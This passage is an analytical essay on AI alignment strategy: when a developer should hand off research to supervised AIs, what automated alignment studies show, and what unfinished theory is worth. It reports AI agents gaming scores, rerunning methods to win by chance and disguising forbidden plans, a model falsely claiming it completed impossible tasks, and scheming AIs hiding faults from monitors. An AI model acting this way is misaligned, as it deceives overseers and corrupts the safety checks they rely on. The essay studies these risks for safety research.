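If the job would take humans 25 to 125 years, supervised AIs couldn't finish it under Plan C, even with a full twelve-month lead. Under Plan A, they could finish it if it were near the low end of that range. The analysis's estimate is very rough, but the comparison suggests that only a developer with years to spare can supervise everything and still finish the job.

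Kokotajlo also thinks three months is far too short, for reasons that don't depend on these figures. Misaligned AIs may hide their faults, and he expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and perhaps restart some training runs.

### The case for an early handoff

In the analysis, either the company's rival or the company's own AIs might cause a catastrophe. Supervising the AIs reduces the danger from them but increases the danger from the rival, because it slows down the AIs that are supposed to deal with the rival. According to the analysis, if supervision makes the AIs at least ten times too slow, the company should hand off to them instead.

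The company should also hand off the work early. Nobody will be checking the AIs' work closely enough to stop them if they are scheming, so the author agrees with Greenblatt and Stastny that weaker AIs are safer. An early handoff also leaves the AIs more of the lead to use. If the company waits too long, its AIs may no longer be able to finish in time, and it may train more capable ones to compensate. That would use up more of the lead, so it might then need even more capable AIs.

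For alignment theory, this largely cancels the benefit of control. When the lead is short, the burden of supervision becomes a reason to bring forward the handoff that the pause was supposed to postpone. People would need theory for judging the AIs within weeks or months of Min-H. They would also have to rely on it more heavily, since they would have no effective control if the judgement were wrong.

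A company could compromise by handing off some tasks and supervising others. Redwood Research calls this partial deference and suggests, for example, that humans could keep making the strategic decisions until later AIs were fit to take them over. This would give people more time to check the work that most needs it. But conceptual research takes the most effort to check, and mistakes in it could decide whether the next generation of AIs is safe.

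The analysis broadly accepts the case for early handoff, but lists several ways it could fail. The company in the lead may not be a responsible one. More capable AIs might be less likely to scheme, for example because they could learn from fewer and better training tasks. The argument also treats a handoff to scheming AIs after one month as no worse than the same mistake after six. But an early catastrophe would remove the chance that governments reach an agreement, or that the rival stumbles, in the extra five months.

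A commenter added that the AIs might be misaligned without scheming. For instance, an AI might not yet have realised that its aims conflict with those of humans, so it would have nothing to hide during tests. The handoff requires better conceptual reasoning, which would make the AI more likely to notice the conflict afterwards.

The author also admits that the ratio of 100 to 500 doesn't come from a calculation, and that the real figure might be only 10. At 10, the company would need two and a half years of research in three months. Supervised AIs could just about manage that, but it would use up the whole lead.

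## Whether AI labour can shorten the lag

People who make the lag argument usually assume that humans will do the theory. If AI systems did much of the work, a result that would have taken decades might take years, and theory could meet a deadline that human theorists would miss. How much time this saves depends on which part of the work gets faster. For example, faster mathematics would hardly have shortened the twelve years between Turing's paper and the Manchester Baby.

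### Five stages between a problem and its use

A piece of theory goes through roughly five stages before it helps anyone. Research on shutdown gives an example of each.

| Stage | Example from research on shutdown | How people can recognise success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the question | Deciding what it means for an agent to accept being switched off | No agreed test |
| Deriving results | Proving what follows from Thornley's six conditions | A valid proof |
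| Checking them | Confirming that the proof is valid and that the conditions describe a real system | Software can check a formal proof, but people have to judge the conditions |
| Turning them into methods | Finding a way to train models that accept shutdown | Tests of how the models behave |
| Adoption | Getting developers to use the method, or to rely on the theory in a decision | Developers do so |

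AI helps most where success is easy to recognise, and Byrnes thought mathematics came first for this reason. If only experienced people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they often disagree, thousands of AI attempts mostly give those people more to review.

### Deriving results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so about one in eleven led to a published result. Most of the results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. Finding the ten earlier solutions described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's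 own prices.

A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error undermined the main argument of one, and the other two depended on the same construction, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, and more mistakes probably remain. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about the proofs without Lean code.

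Software can check a formal proof quickly. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean had run the code through its checker by the next day and had "full confidence" in the proof. Programmers have written the core of the checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Human referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, and could not certify it.

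Some alignment theory is work of this sort. Once Thornley had written down his six conditions, what followed from them was a mathematical question. A theorist who can state a conjecture that precisely might now get an answer in an afternoon. But the model failed on most of its 4,000 problems, and OpenAI has not published the failures, although Sutherland thinks it should. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the conjectures that matter to alignment resemble the ones that are easy for AI.

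### Why a definition is harder than a theorem

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises mean what a reader thinks they mean. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the code does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, so no computer had checked the argument that readers saw in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one.

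Even translating a definition that mathematicians agree on can be slow. Buzzard (2025), a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalls a challenge to formalise a theorem in Lean. The theorem's author had reduced it, in under ten lines, to a more elementary statement with a proof of about eight pages. Volunteers formalised the eight pages in six months, but the ten lines, which used technical objects that Lean's library did not yet contain, took them more than a year. Buzzard has always argued against trusting AI to formalise definitions.

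Alignment theorists often have to choose a definition before anyone can translate it into a formal language. Suppose one of them defines an honest AI as one whose answers its evaluators would mark as true. An AI mathematician might quickly prove that some training method always produces honest AIs in this sense, and Lean would accept the proof. But the definition also fits the system in Friedl and colleagues' weather example that tells its evaluators whatever they will believe about the sunshine. Software can't find this fault because the theorem is true, yet relying on the theorem could be disastrous.

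Fast derivation could still help theorists choose between definitions. They could write down twenty definitions of honesty, have an AI work out what each one permits, and discard any that permits an obvious lie. Without AI, each definition might take months to explore. This screening would catch only faults whose consequences somebody recognises as wrong, so a subtler mistake could go unnoticed in all twenty.

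AI may already be finding some of its own questions. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the questions it answered. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, because they were so specific or went against expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. Anthropic describes a result about the Riemann zeta function that Claude found in August while working on a different request. Claude suggested that a human number theorist check the result.

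An AI that can find questions may not find ones that matter. Buzzard looked at thirty of the OpenAI manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were relevant. That would be a good rate in pure mathematics, where an irrelevant theorem wastes only a little of the reader's time. But an alignment theorist who picked the wrong question could spend years proving true things about a system that nobody will build, and an AI working from the same question would produce the same irrelevant proofs faster.

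### Turning ideas into methods

Once theorists have a result, someone has to turn it into a way of training or testing models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) tested how much of this work AI can do. The study covered ten alignment failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each failure, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to reduce it.

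An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and try it on a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results, and they kept trying for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had covered:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

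For example, a model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if just one benchmark shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving the model on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The study rejected methods that clearly made a model less capable, but every winning method lowered the score on an instruction-following test, by about 10 to 12 points for half of the failures. The test had only 200 questions, so the study's check could not distinguish drops of that size from chance.

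Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

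But the comparison was unequal, as the study acknowledges. The researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, whereas the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the method is. If someone measured 150 equally good methods with a typical error of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%, yet Anthropic says Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

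The study is better evidence that agents can search through methods on a scale people can't match, once people have decided what to measure. The agents also didn't need people to tell them where to start, since thirty runs that began with one of the human ideas did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents had first read the human literature, and they relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same published technique. The agents closed 29.4% of the gap in a run with the literature review and 20.7% in a run without it, though a single run of each kind is weak evidence.

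This suggests that a published theoretical idea might no longer have to wait years for an engineer to notice and try it. The study did not test that directly, because the agents mostly refined existing training techniques. An idea like Thornley's would also need a benchmark showing whether a model really has the intended preferences.

Chen and colleagues then tried a task closer to what an AI developer would need. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

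The experiment was meant to resemble a future in which an AI aligns a stronger successor, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the Opus checkpoint, scoring 156 to its 158 on the study's index of general capability. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve the same audit score that the study used to compare the two versions of Opus. The study did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on them.

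The agents occasionally cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported as its best had been flagged.

The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitor was itself Opus 4.8 and may have missed some attempts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of them, since the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, though that may not be true of later models.

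### From a working method to adoption

A developer can adopt a training method without understanding why it works, as long as it improves the right scores. In that case AI could make adoption much faster too. An AI that understood both Turing's paper and telephone switches might have made Flowers and Newman's wartime work easier.

Adoption takes longer when people need to understand what they are adopting. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found even the summaries of OpenAI's October manuscripts, at about 40 pages, overwhelming. Melissa Lee, another mathematician, wrote that a colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend months studying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to learn how it works, though they already know it is correct.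 Terence Tao argued in an October lecture, described in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, that solving problems is only a means to the broader ends of mathematics.

Alignment theory for judging an AI will often need this slower kind of adoption, because the people deciding on a handoff need good reason to believe the theory applies. They could ask the AIs to assess the theory and all the other evidence, but then they would need some reason to trust the assessment.

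### How honest AIs could produce a false safety case

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps humans judge the next. The humans and agents produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys those agents, and they help judge their successors. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming, but argue that the plan could still lead a developer to deploy a dangerous AI with great confidence.

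Their argument begins with what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Some are easy to supervise. People can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though it is hard to specify what makes it one. Other fuzzy tasks are harder to supervise because human judgement on them is systematically wrong. Alignment research has many of these, because nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to study it in safer settings, or study weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about how a powerful AI would act in the dangerous situation.

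An agent that learns from flawed human judgement will produce flawed research, and Bowkis and colleagues expect its mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers. If people reward agents for research that looks right, training will leave only the errors that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could read the name. Later, agents may design the measures that other agents try to improve, and a flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that used it.

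Even if every study were sound, the agents could combine the results incorrectly. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI is scheming, and ten studies look for signs of it. Each study would certainly find no signs if the AI were not scheming, and would have a one-in-three chance of finding none if it were. If all ten find none and the studies are independent, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000.

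Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that would make them find no sign of scheming even if the AI was scheming. The chance that the AI is scheming is then about 2.4%. Another thousand studies with the same assumption would barely lower that chance. The agents have the same weights and training data, so they would probably share many such assumptions, some of which would be hard for anyone to identify.

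Science usually recovers from this kind of mistake. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of special relativity forced them to give it up. Their error did little harm in the decades it lasted, but a developer that is wrong about a powerful AI may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

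Most of this is argument rather than experiment, but Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence from models of early 2026. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks, it falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had completed them. People caught these false reports, so they are only weak evidence about errors that nobody catches. OpenAI's sign error is a closer analogy in one respect, because a single mistake spread to three manuscripts. It also shows the advantage mathematicians have, since the company found the error within a day and nobody had yet built anything dangerous on it.

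If Wentworth is right that early AI will typically produce alignment research that looks right and isn't, AI labour could make the problem worse by producing more of it. Suppose 1% of the papers that agents write contain real progress, and reviewers judge any paper correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 papers, the reviewers would accept nine of the ten good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones. Only one in twelve accepted papers would be good, and writing 100,000 papers instead would not improve that ratio. Improving it would require agents that write better papers or reviewers that make fewer mistakes.

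### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith agrees that conceptual research is hard to judge, but he thinks automated experiments could make it easier to judge. He distinguishes it from research that only has to raise a number, such as a benchmark score, and from what he calls normal science, which relies on experiments and mathematics. People have a good record of judging normal science. He counts much alignment research as normal science, so he expects AI to automate a lot of it. Developers could then use AI labour to learn how to judge the remaining conceptual work.

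Some of these experiments would test ways of judging a piece of research directly. Researchers could have one AI argue for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, and see whether a person who doesn't know the answer picks the right side. They could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see what kind of AI assistance helps people spot them. With enough automated researchers, a developer could try thousands of variations.

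Other experiments would test whether the AI that produced the research can be trusted. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's long, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary person could hardly have invented it. A superintelligence could have, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence coming from one. Researchers could train an AI on easy problems, test it on harder ones whose answers they can still check, and use the results to predict its performance on problems they can't check. This would not work on a scheming AI, so Carlsmith treats that danger separately.

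Bowkis and colleagues suggest some of the same experiments, including tests on finished research that an AI has not seen, but they are less confident about what the results would prove. Nobody can directly measure how well an AI does a task if nobody can tell good work from bad. A debate method that works for questions with known answers might fail when the judge has to weigh a thousand related studies. They think researchers could address this problem either by improving human judgement of the real task or by understanding generalisation well enough to predict it. Understanding generalisation is partly a problem for theorists. If Carlsmith's route depends on solving it, people may have to finish some theory before they can trust AI to do the rest.

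Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work slightly differently in *Three types of automated alignment work*. Empirical research means running experiments towards a given goal. Conceptual research means working out what the goal should be and how to measure progress towards it. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI more aligned, for example by checking its training data. He counts designing benchmarks as conceptual, although experimenters usually do it themselves and often find it the hardest part. By this division, the agents in Anthropic's study took over experiments and direct work, but people had already done the conceptual work of deciding what to measure.

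Cotton-Barratt sees little need to hurry the automation of experiments, because it requires almost the same skills as automating capabilities research and will probably happen anyway. He would rather prepare for it by working out what the automated experimenters should measure. Some theory would then become more valuable as AI improves. A good definition of honesty would be more useful to a developer with 100,000 agents that can optimise for it than to one with ten human engineers, though a bad definition would also do more harm.

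Direct work might succeed even without a good measure of alignment. Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI that already cares somewhat about being aligned, is honest with itself, and helps decide how its own training should change it. He compares this to meditation rather than neurosurgery on oneself. People might find a process like this that produces aligned AIs before they can measure alignment well. Optimising for their best benchmark could then give them a worse AI than trusting the process would.

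But it would be hard to know whether the process had worked, and it could fail with any new generation. Cotton-Barratt therefore sees experiments and direct work mainly as ways to avoid catastrophe until AI can do good conceptual research. He thinks people who automated that research would be more or less done, because the AIs could work out how to automate everything else. Unfortunately, conceptual research is also the work on which an AI's progress is hardest to judge.

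### If capabilities research speeds up more

AI labour can shorten the lag and still leave theorists worse off, because it can also bring the deadline closer. Suppose a theorist has a nine-year project and a ten-year deadline. If AI then makes theory three times as fast and capabilities research ten times as fast, the theorist will finish in three years, but the deadline will arrive in one.

Capabilities research may well be easier to automate than alignment research. A researcher who wants a more capable model can train one, run a benchmark, change something and try again. Alignment researchers can do this for known failures, as Anthropic's agents did, but Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI has been working for days. Each of their agents made about 30 attempts in at most 48 hours, but would have managed only one if every test had taken two days. Chen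 and colleagues therefore think alignment could improve more slowly than capability even if AI automates both.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capabilities researchers also have trouble judging AI's work. Models cheat on coding tasks, and an AI that flatters its developers could persuade them to follow a bad research plan. Companies that want AI to design drugs or plan business strategy will need better ways to judge such work, and have plenty of money to spend on finding them. Alignment researchers could use the same methods. Many of their experiments also need less computing power than capabilities experiments do, although that might change if they had to retrain large models from scratch to prevent scheming.

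He also sees limits to this reassurance. A capabilities researcher who trusts a bad result may waste an expensive training run and start again, but a safety researcher who makes the same mistake may not get a second attempt. Companies might also prioritize capabilities research and leave other sciences until much later. By the time they learned to judge work that is harder to measure, they might have little time left and be using AIs much more likely to scheme.

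The year's mathematical results don't settle which kind of research will gain more from AI. Understanding AI says the skills behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and notes that they resemble the skills needed to make AI models more capable. If both are true, AI could greatly speed up capabilities research and the proof of alignment theorems, but people would still have to choose the definitions at their own pace.

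## What unfinished theory is worth when AI systems take over the research

If AI systems take over alignment research within a few years, a theorist with a thirty-year project won't finish it before then. In his 2025 essay on long-horizon research, Nesov argues that such a project may still be worth starting, because the AIs could continue it.

### Nesov's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

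1. When AIs take over alignment research, humans can choose some of its directions, and the AIs' own judgement will settle the rest.
2. Humans can direct AIs better along a line of research that humans already partly understand.
3. Theorists can improve that understanding in the time left, even on problems they would need decades to solve.
4. So unfinished theory has value now, because without it humans would have to rely more on the AIs' judgement.

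Even someone who is sure that AIs will do all the research in two years could accept this argument, because by then the theory only has to be clear enough to hand over. Nesov thinks the argument applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, the study of rational choice. Interpretability and control are more likely to be useful soon without any help from future AIs.

Unfinished theory might save the AIs time, but perhaps not much. One commenter on Nesov's essay asked whether some ideas would take so much superintelligence to complete that early human progress would hardly matter. If AIs could redo five years of human theory in an afternoon, starting with that theory would save them only a few hours. But if people left the theory to the AIs, they would be trusting them to pick the right problem, and Nesov wants to reduce that kind of trust.

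He also assumes that AIs will do honest, useful research while people can still direct it. Another commenter rejected this outright, expecting the AIs to be misaligned, and called the argument a way for people to feel better about what they were already doing. A half-built theory would do little to protect against AIs that sabotaged the research. It would also miss the design argument's deadline, because AIs can't finish a theory that people need to build them.

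### Whether AI researchers need direction

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested something close to the second premise in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026. They asked teams of Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23.

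Nine agents, each with a different and rather vague research direction, reached 0.97 in five days. Nine agents without assigned directions improved more slowly and ended lower because they soon settled on the same few approaches. But in preliminary tests, when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse with those than with vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed when the agents tried them.

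In the later study by Chen and colleagues, giving each of five agents a different human idea to start from didn't help, though the agents already had some direction from the literature they had read.

In both studies the agents received a score after each attempt, so they could see when an approach was failing. Theorists seldom have such a score, so an AI that starts in a bad direction may never find out. Direction therefore probably matters more in theoretical work than it did in either experiment. But if agents mainly need help to avoid all trying the same thing, a page of one-line topics would be enough, and years of partial theory would add little. Wen and colleagues are unsure whether good research needs taste or just diversity.

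### One problem at three stages

Wentworth and Lorell's work on shared concepts gives some idea of what a more developed theory could add. Suppose two people each record a thousand flips of the same bent coin. The coin's bias accounts for everything their records have in common, and each person can estimate it well from their own record. Wentworth and Lorell call this kind of hidden variable a natural latent. Neither person could estimate the bias to ten decimal places, but if both rounded their estimates to the nearest tenth, they would usually agree. The rounded figure would account for slightly less of what the records share.

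Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that people can always make a trade like this at a limited cost. Let X and Y be the two records and V any hidden variable. The version that Lorell eventually proved says that there is a variable Γ, computed from the records, such that

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)]

where C is the same number in every case. The first term on each side measures what the records still reveal about each other once the variable is known. The other terms on the left measure how unsure someone with only one record would be about Γ. Those on the right measure how much the second record would add to what that person knows about V. If C is small, two agents that share a rough concept also share a sharp one at little extra cost.

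An AI research team could receive this topic in three forms:

| What the AIs receive | What they could do | What they would have to decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| A wish: "Find out when an AI's concepts match ours" | Propose definitions and run experiments | What a concept is, what counts as a match and when they have succeeded |
| A precise problem: the inequality above | Look for a proof or counterexample that software can check | Whether the answer matters for alignment, and what to ask next |
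| A half-built framework: the inequality, its purpose and the attempts that failed | Avoid known dead ends, test related conjectures and look for uses | Which parts of the framework to trust |

If the AIs are given only the wish that a model's concepts match people's, they might decide that the concepts match when the model uses words as people do. The AI in Friedl and colleagues' weather example could pass that test while telling its evaluators whatever they expected to hear.

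The precise problem was well suited to AI. Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof in April 2025, and in August they published their own proof, with C equal to nine, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (the symbol means "there exists"). About two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that one step was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) repaired that step by measuring the errors differently, but this did not prove the original claim. In August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models, Lorell published a proof in Lean with C equal to 1,771. Other people using AI soon reduced C to 698 and then to 96. Numerical tests suggest that the smallest possible value is about two.

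People still had to check that the AIs had proved the right thing. One contributor extended the result to more than two records, then noticed that the proof covered a weaker condition than the one intended. Another had written out the original conjecture in Lean, without using AI, before Lorell's proof appeared, and so could confirm that the proof also established this independent version without trusting anything an AI had written.

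The framework is more useful for deciding what to do next. For example, one contributor wanted a neater theorem that required Γ to do at least as well as V on the first term. Someone else's copy of Claude found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin and Y an unreliable copy of it, and let V reveal X 1% of the time and otherwise stay blank. Any Γ that meets this requirement has at least 100 times V's error on the remaining terms, and the ratio grows without limit as V reveals X more rarely. A later team with this record could go straight to the weaker versions that the counterexample doesn't rule out.

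The record wouldn't save much time if an AI could find the same counterexample in minutes, but a human view of the problem's purpose is harder to replace. The contributor who wanted the neater theorem admitted spending a lot of AI labour on a problem that didn't seem particularly important to the wider research programme, partly because it was a fun challenge. A team of AIs given only the inequality might spend far more labour on problems that matter just as little to the programme.

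### The cost of theory and the risk of passing on mistakes

Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make this kind of research ten times less useful. He granted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI than nothing, but he was highly sceptical that it is worth more than the other safety work the same people could have done. Nesov's argument doesn't settle this, because it shows that unfinished theory has some value but not how much. It also applies to unfinished experiments, which AIs could pick up. The case for theory over experiments therefore depends on how much harder it would be for people to judge the AIs' theoretical work without preparation.

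Charbel-Raphaël also warned that flawed theory could be harmful if AIs inherited it. The first proof about natural latents, which was false, shows how this might happen. When Wentworth and Lorell published it, they expected to base nearly all their later work on it and largely abandon the looser of their two definitions. If AIs had taken over their research that September, they might have inherited both the proof and a plan that relied on it.

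In that case the damage would probably have been small, because the conjecture was true and an AI might have found the faulty step. A bad definition would be more dangerous. No proof checker would reject it, and it could lead thousands of copies of an AI to make the kind of shared mistake that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

Charbel-Raphaël suggested giving the AIs less but better guidance, perhaps about research methods or verification. Theorists could also label the parts of the theory they doubt, so that the AIs check those first. Withholding the theory altogether wouldn't remove the risk, because the AIs would take their assumptions from elsewhere, as Chen and colleagues' agents took theirs from the literature.

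He also suggested that the reasoning might be motivated, since Nesov's argument gives theorists a reason to continue work they already like. That is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't affect whether the premises are true.

### Who would put the AIs to work on it

Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, pointed out that somebody has to assign AIs to the unfinished research. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a research direction, their AI workforce probably won't pursue it, and the earlier human work will be wasted. He had only some hope that the AIs would recognise its value themselves and persuade the leaders. He therefore wanted theorists to build credibility now and agree on how their research would help. Good credentials would also help them get hired to supervise large numbers of AIs.

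Jurkovic's worry applies most to the theory furthest from practice, which company leaders have the least reason to respect. But Wentworth thought Jurkovic was worrying about the wrong people, because no company was far ahead of the others and each released its best models fairly soon, so outside researchers could direct the AIs themselves. They would need skill in using AI researchers more than the approval of company leaders.

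Lucas Teixeira replied that companies control the computing power and, once AIs could automate research, would use far more of it for their own projects, leaving outsiders unable to compete. Wentworth answered that only one of several companies has to keep selling access, and he doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold alignment research back.

Thane Ruthenis thought that all the leading companies might stop selling their best models at about the same level of ability. The models might be too useful for cyberattacks, or worth more to the companies as workers than as products. Outsiders would then have to use older models, and a 90-day delay could leave them as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. OpenAI released those two models about four years apart, so for this to happen, progress would have to be about 16 times as fast as it was then.

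Evidence from 2026 supports both sides, since outsiders can direct good AI researchers but not always the best ones. Lorell and the other contributors could use commercial models, and OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Yet Quanta Magazine reports that the first historically significant proof by an AI, in May, came from an internal OpenAI model that the public could not use.

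Theorists may also find a sponsor outside the AI companies. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a team member says they joined partly to try speeding up their research with AI, and that it isn't clear how much this will help. They had worried that automating alignment research might also improve AI capabilities and so shorten the time left, but they think Resolution will probably avoid that. Theorists who take this route still need credibility, because they have to persuade whoever pays for the AIs.

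### Which human work gains value

If Nesov is right, theorists should put more effort into stating problems well. Quanta reports that AI's greatest mathematical successes have been on problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left thousands of them. In May, OpenAI's model found a counterexample to his 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Erdős had stated the question precisely enough for a machine to answer it nearly thirty years after his death. Alignment theorists can't simply do the same, because they often have to choose their definitions first.

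Criteria for success become more valuable too. One commenter on Nesov's essay concluded that if AI help is close, the most important things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work. Wen and colleagues similarly think that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Their agents found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. For instance, an agent could discover a hidden answer by submitting both possible answers and seeing which raised its score. Before an AI proposes a definition of honesty, a theorist could prepare by listing cases that any such definition has to classify correctly, such as the AI that invents reports of sunshine.

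Researchers usually publish what worked and leave out promising ideas that didn't, as Wen and colleagues point out, whereas automated researchers record every attempt by default. Many theorists have never written down their failed attempts. Spending a few days doing so could save other people from repeating them, and might show an AI why an attractive definition fails.

Long derivations lose value as AI takes over the research. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on a proof that turned out to be wrong, and a year later Lorell got a valid one in about a month with AI. Derivations may still be worth doing by hand to understand the subject. Lorell wants a simpler proof with a much smaller value for the constant C, because he expects a value close to the true one to reveal more about the structure of the problem, but he hopes to use AI for that as well.

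Jurkovic would also postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little labour compared with other work. Suppose that each year AI halves the time coding takes. A project that takes 12 months now would take three if it started in two years. Waiting would save nine months of labour, but the result would arrive after 27 months instead of 12, so waiting makes sense only if nobody needs the result earlier. Jurkovic also noted that working software may be what convinces a company's leaders that a research direction is serious, which is a reason not to wait.

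Some work may be less suitable for AIs even if they could do it faster. The commenter who stressed verification cited hiding things from AIs and questions whose answers are hard to explain or judge. People have more reason to doubt an AI's good faith than a colleague's. Manheim replied that AIs could still be useful on such questions, though people should demand more before accepting their answers.

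### Dividing effort between short and long timelines

The value of unfinished theory also depends on which timelines people plan for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AIs fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" here means how much good an effort would do in a given scenario, regardless of the scenario's likelihood. For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.

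That future is 29% or 54% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, depending on which of the note's two sets of estimates is used. The main reason is that very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would reduce the risk by that much more in the 2027 scenario. Funders probably wouldn't, because large sums are hard to spend well in a hurry. The estimates are fragile, and the authors say they could have ranked the two scenarios the other way on a different day.

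Theory looks quite different from the urgent work Forethought has in mind for 2027. If a theorist's work would cut the risk by a tenth as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, in line with Charbel-Raphaël's guess, its leverage would be 13 to 15 times as high in the 2035 scenario. AIs would also have less opportunity to continue the theory in the 2027 scenario, because Forethought expects superintelligence to come soon after automated AI research. Nesov's argument doesn't need long timelines, but it is stronger if AIs have years rather than weeks to work under human direction.

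If everyone did urgent work now and left theory until it was clear that timelines were long, as some people recommend, the field would have no active theorists and would take years to rebuild. Forethought makes the general point that people can't always postpone work aimed at longer timelines without losing something. Experienced people who could do either have good reason to choose urgent work. Those much better suited to theory could continue with it, starting with the problem statements, success criteria and records of failure that would be useful even if AIs took over the research in 2027.

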